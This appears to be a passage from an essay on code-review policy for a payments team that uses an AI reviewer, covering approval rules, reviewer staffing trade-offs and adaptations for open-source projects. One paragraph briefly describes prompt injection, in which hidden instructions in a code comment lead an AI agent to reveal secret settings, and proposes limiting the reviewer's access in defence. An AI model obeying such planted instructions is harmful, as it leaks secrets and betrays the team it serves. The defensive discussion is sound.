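- If an author and a reviewer still disagree after a 15-minute call, a third engineer decides and records the reason. An objection to an authentication change blocks the merge until the objector withdraws it or the team lead overrules it in writing.
- Authors state which parts of the code AI wrote, and reviewers state which of their comments AI drafted.
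- One engineer owns the AI's instructions for three months at a time, and two people must approve any edit to them. Individuals may choose the length and tone of the AI's comments but not which defects it looks for.
- Fuller human review returns for four weeks if customers are affected by a serious defect that was visible in a PR, if the vendor replaces the AI reviewer's model, or if only one person could still repair the authentication code unaided. During that time, two colleagues read every change except formatting fixes, without seeing any AI comments first.
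- The team discusses the policy every quarter. If the team does not renew it after six months, the rules for fuller human review apply until it does.

The remaining terms depend on the code change. The table shows them for a formatting fix, a receipt download page that Deniz builds, and a new way of checking login tokens (the temporary codes that keep a user logged in).

| | Formatting fix | Receipts page by Deniz | New login-token check |
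|---|---|---|---|
| What puts it in this group | A program confirms that the code's structure is the same before and after | The author has been on the team for less than a year | It edits a file on the authentication list, whatever its description |
| What the AI does | Nothing | Explains problems to Deniz without writing the fixes | Checks the author's draft, then runs a security review that colleagues see after commenting |
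| Who approves it | One colleague approves the day's fixes together before release | One experienced colleague, after discussing the design with Deniz | Ruth or Karim, and a colleague who is learning the code |
| What happens after the merge | Nothing further | Deniz explains the page at the weekly meeting | The author and one approver watch login failures for a day and can switch the change off |

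The formatting fix needs no AI, because an ordinary program can compare the code's structure exactly, and a misleading description won't affect the result. The team would have liked to drop human approval here too, but the payment card standard calls for documented approval. One colleague therefore approves the fixes in a daily batch, which takes a few minutes.

The team uses a fixed list of files to determine what counts as an authentication change. This prevents the error in Kamalı and colleagues' example, where a wrong description led to the wrong reviewer. The list can go out of date, so the team makes the owner of the AI's instructions responsible for updating it. If someone moves part of the login check to a new file, the owner has to add that file.

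For the receipts page, the team gives up some speed to teach Deniz. If the AI supplied finished fixes, Deniz might merge the page on Tuesday instead of Thursday, but the reviewer would find it harder to tell what Deniz had understood. Kamalı and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to contribute an architectural insight or a mentoring note before any PR can merge. At 30 PRs a week and five minutes per note, this would take the team two and a half hours a week, and people with nothing to teach would soon write filler. The payments team instead requires a conversation only where someone is likely to learn from it.

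### Expert review or shared knowledge

The hardest choice is who should review authentication changes. Ruth and Karim would find the most defects, but if they review everything, nobody else learns the code. Kamalı and colleagues let a team prioritize expertise for critical code and knowledge sharing for less critical code. This seems sensible for any one PR, but if the team always does this, knowledge of the most critical code never spreads beyond the people who already have it.

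Suppose the other engineers submit 100 authentication changes a year, and 10 contain a serious defect that the tests and the AI reviewer missed. An expert finds 70% of such defects and a learner finds 40%. If their misses are independent and each reviewer spends 45 minutes on a change, the options compare as follows:

| Reviewers | Serious defects missed per year | Reviewing time per year | People learning the code |
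|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.9 | 150 hours | None |
| One expert and one learner | 1.8 | 150 hours | One |
| Two experts and one learner | 0.5 | 225 hours | One |

Replacing one expert with a learner lets through about one more serious defect a year. In a payments service, that could mean a stranger getting into a merchant's account. Keeping both experts carries a less visible risk. If Karim leaves, there will be no other expert to review the changes Ruth writes. Having all three people review each change avoids both problems but takes another 75 hours a year. In practice, reviewers miss some of the same defects, so the real number missed would probably be higher than estimated under every option.

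The gap should narrow as the learner improves. Heander and colleagues cite evidence that developers can take up to a year to become effective reviewers in a new workplace. If the learner's rate rose from 40% to 60% over that year, an expert and a learner would miss 1.2 defects a year instead of 1.8.

The team chooses one expert and one learner, and adds the second expert for the 20% of authentication changes that alter who can log in or what they can do. This takes 15 extra hours a year and lowers the expected number of missed defects to about 1.5, or further if those changes contain more than a fifth of the defects. The team accepts some additional risk now to avoid depending on two people later. A team that expected Ruth and Karim to stay for years, or whose service was under active attack, could reasonably choose two experts.

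### Volunteer projects and very large companies

A volunteer open-source project would answer several of the eight questions differently, because nobody can order a volunteer to review. The payments team can return to fuller human review by postponing new features to make time for reading code. Volunteers may have no more time to give, so the project has to accept fewer changes, for example by limiting how many PRs each newcomer can have open. It might do this when the queue is growing or when a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) wants to quit.

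Accountability is also harder to enforce. A contributor may promise to maintain a feature and then disappear, leaving the work to whoever merged it. The policy should therefore let maintainers refuse a correct change that nobody on the project is willing to maintain. Maintainers usually decide disagreements, although a contributor who is overruled can copy the code and develop a separate version.

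The project also has to decide how much it wants to attract newcomers. A formatting fix may be somebody's first contribution, and a friendly human reply could matter more than the fix. Projects that format all code automatically save reviewers' time but lose an easy way for people to join. When a newcomer's first contribution is a larger feature, the maintainers know less about the author than the payments team knows about Deniz, so they have more reason to ask for an explanation in the author's own words.

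Changes from strangers also create a security problem for the AI reviewer. Kamalı and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide instructions in a code comment to make an AI agent reveal secret settings. An AI reviewer that reads such changes should not be able to see passwords or approve changes. For authentication code, the project would want approval from two trusted maintainers. A project with only one trusted maintainer has to find a second or delay the change.

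A very large company has more people and data, but no single group can know all its code. Kamalı and colleagues recommend an internal platform of shared AI services in which each team can set its own rules, and warn that it needs ongoing maintenance. The company could set minimum rules for every team, such as human approval for changes to authentication and payments, and let teams add their own. Teaching would stay with the people who know the junior engineer. The company could approve each formatting script once, as Meta does.

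Changes to the shared instructions are riskier on a company-wide platform. If the payments team writes a bad rule, it affects eight people, and one of them can correct it the same day. On the platform, a bad rule could affect thousands of teams before anyone traced the problem to it. The platform's owners should therefore try new instructions on a few teams first and make it easy for the others to report exceptions. The company can also collect enough planted defects and incidents to detect declines in oversight that a team of eight would have too little data to notice.

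The company might also send every authentication change to a central security group. That group would see many more attacks than Ruth and Karim do, but the product teams would learn less about their own login code and might have to wait for a reviewer in another time zone. If the service failed at night, the on-call engineer might never have read the code.

A team's tolerance for mistakes matters as well as its size. Kamalı and colleagues contrast a defence contractor, which might use AI only to analyse risk and keep every human approval, with a startup that tolerates minor AI mistakes in order to release faster. A payments startup has reasons to follow both approaches. It could apply the looser rules to its help pages and the stricter ones to the code that charges cards.
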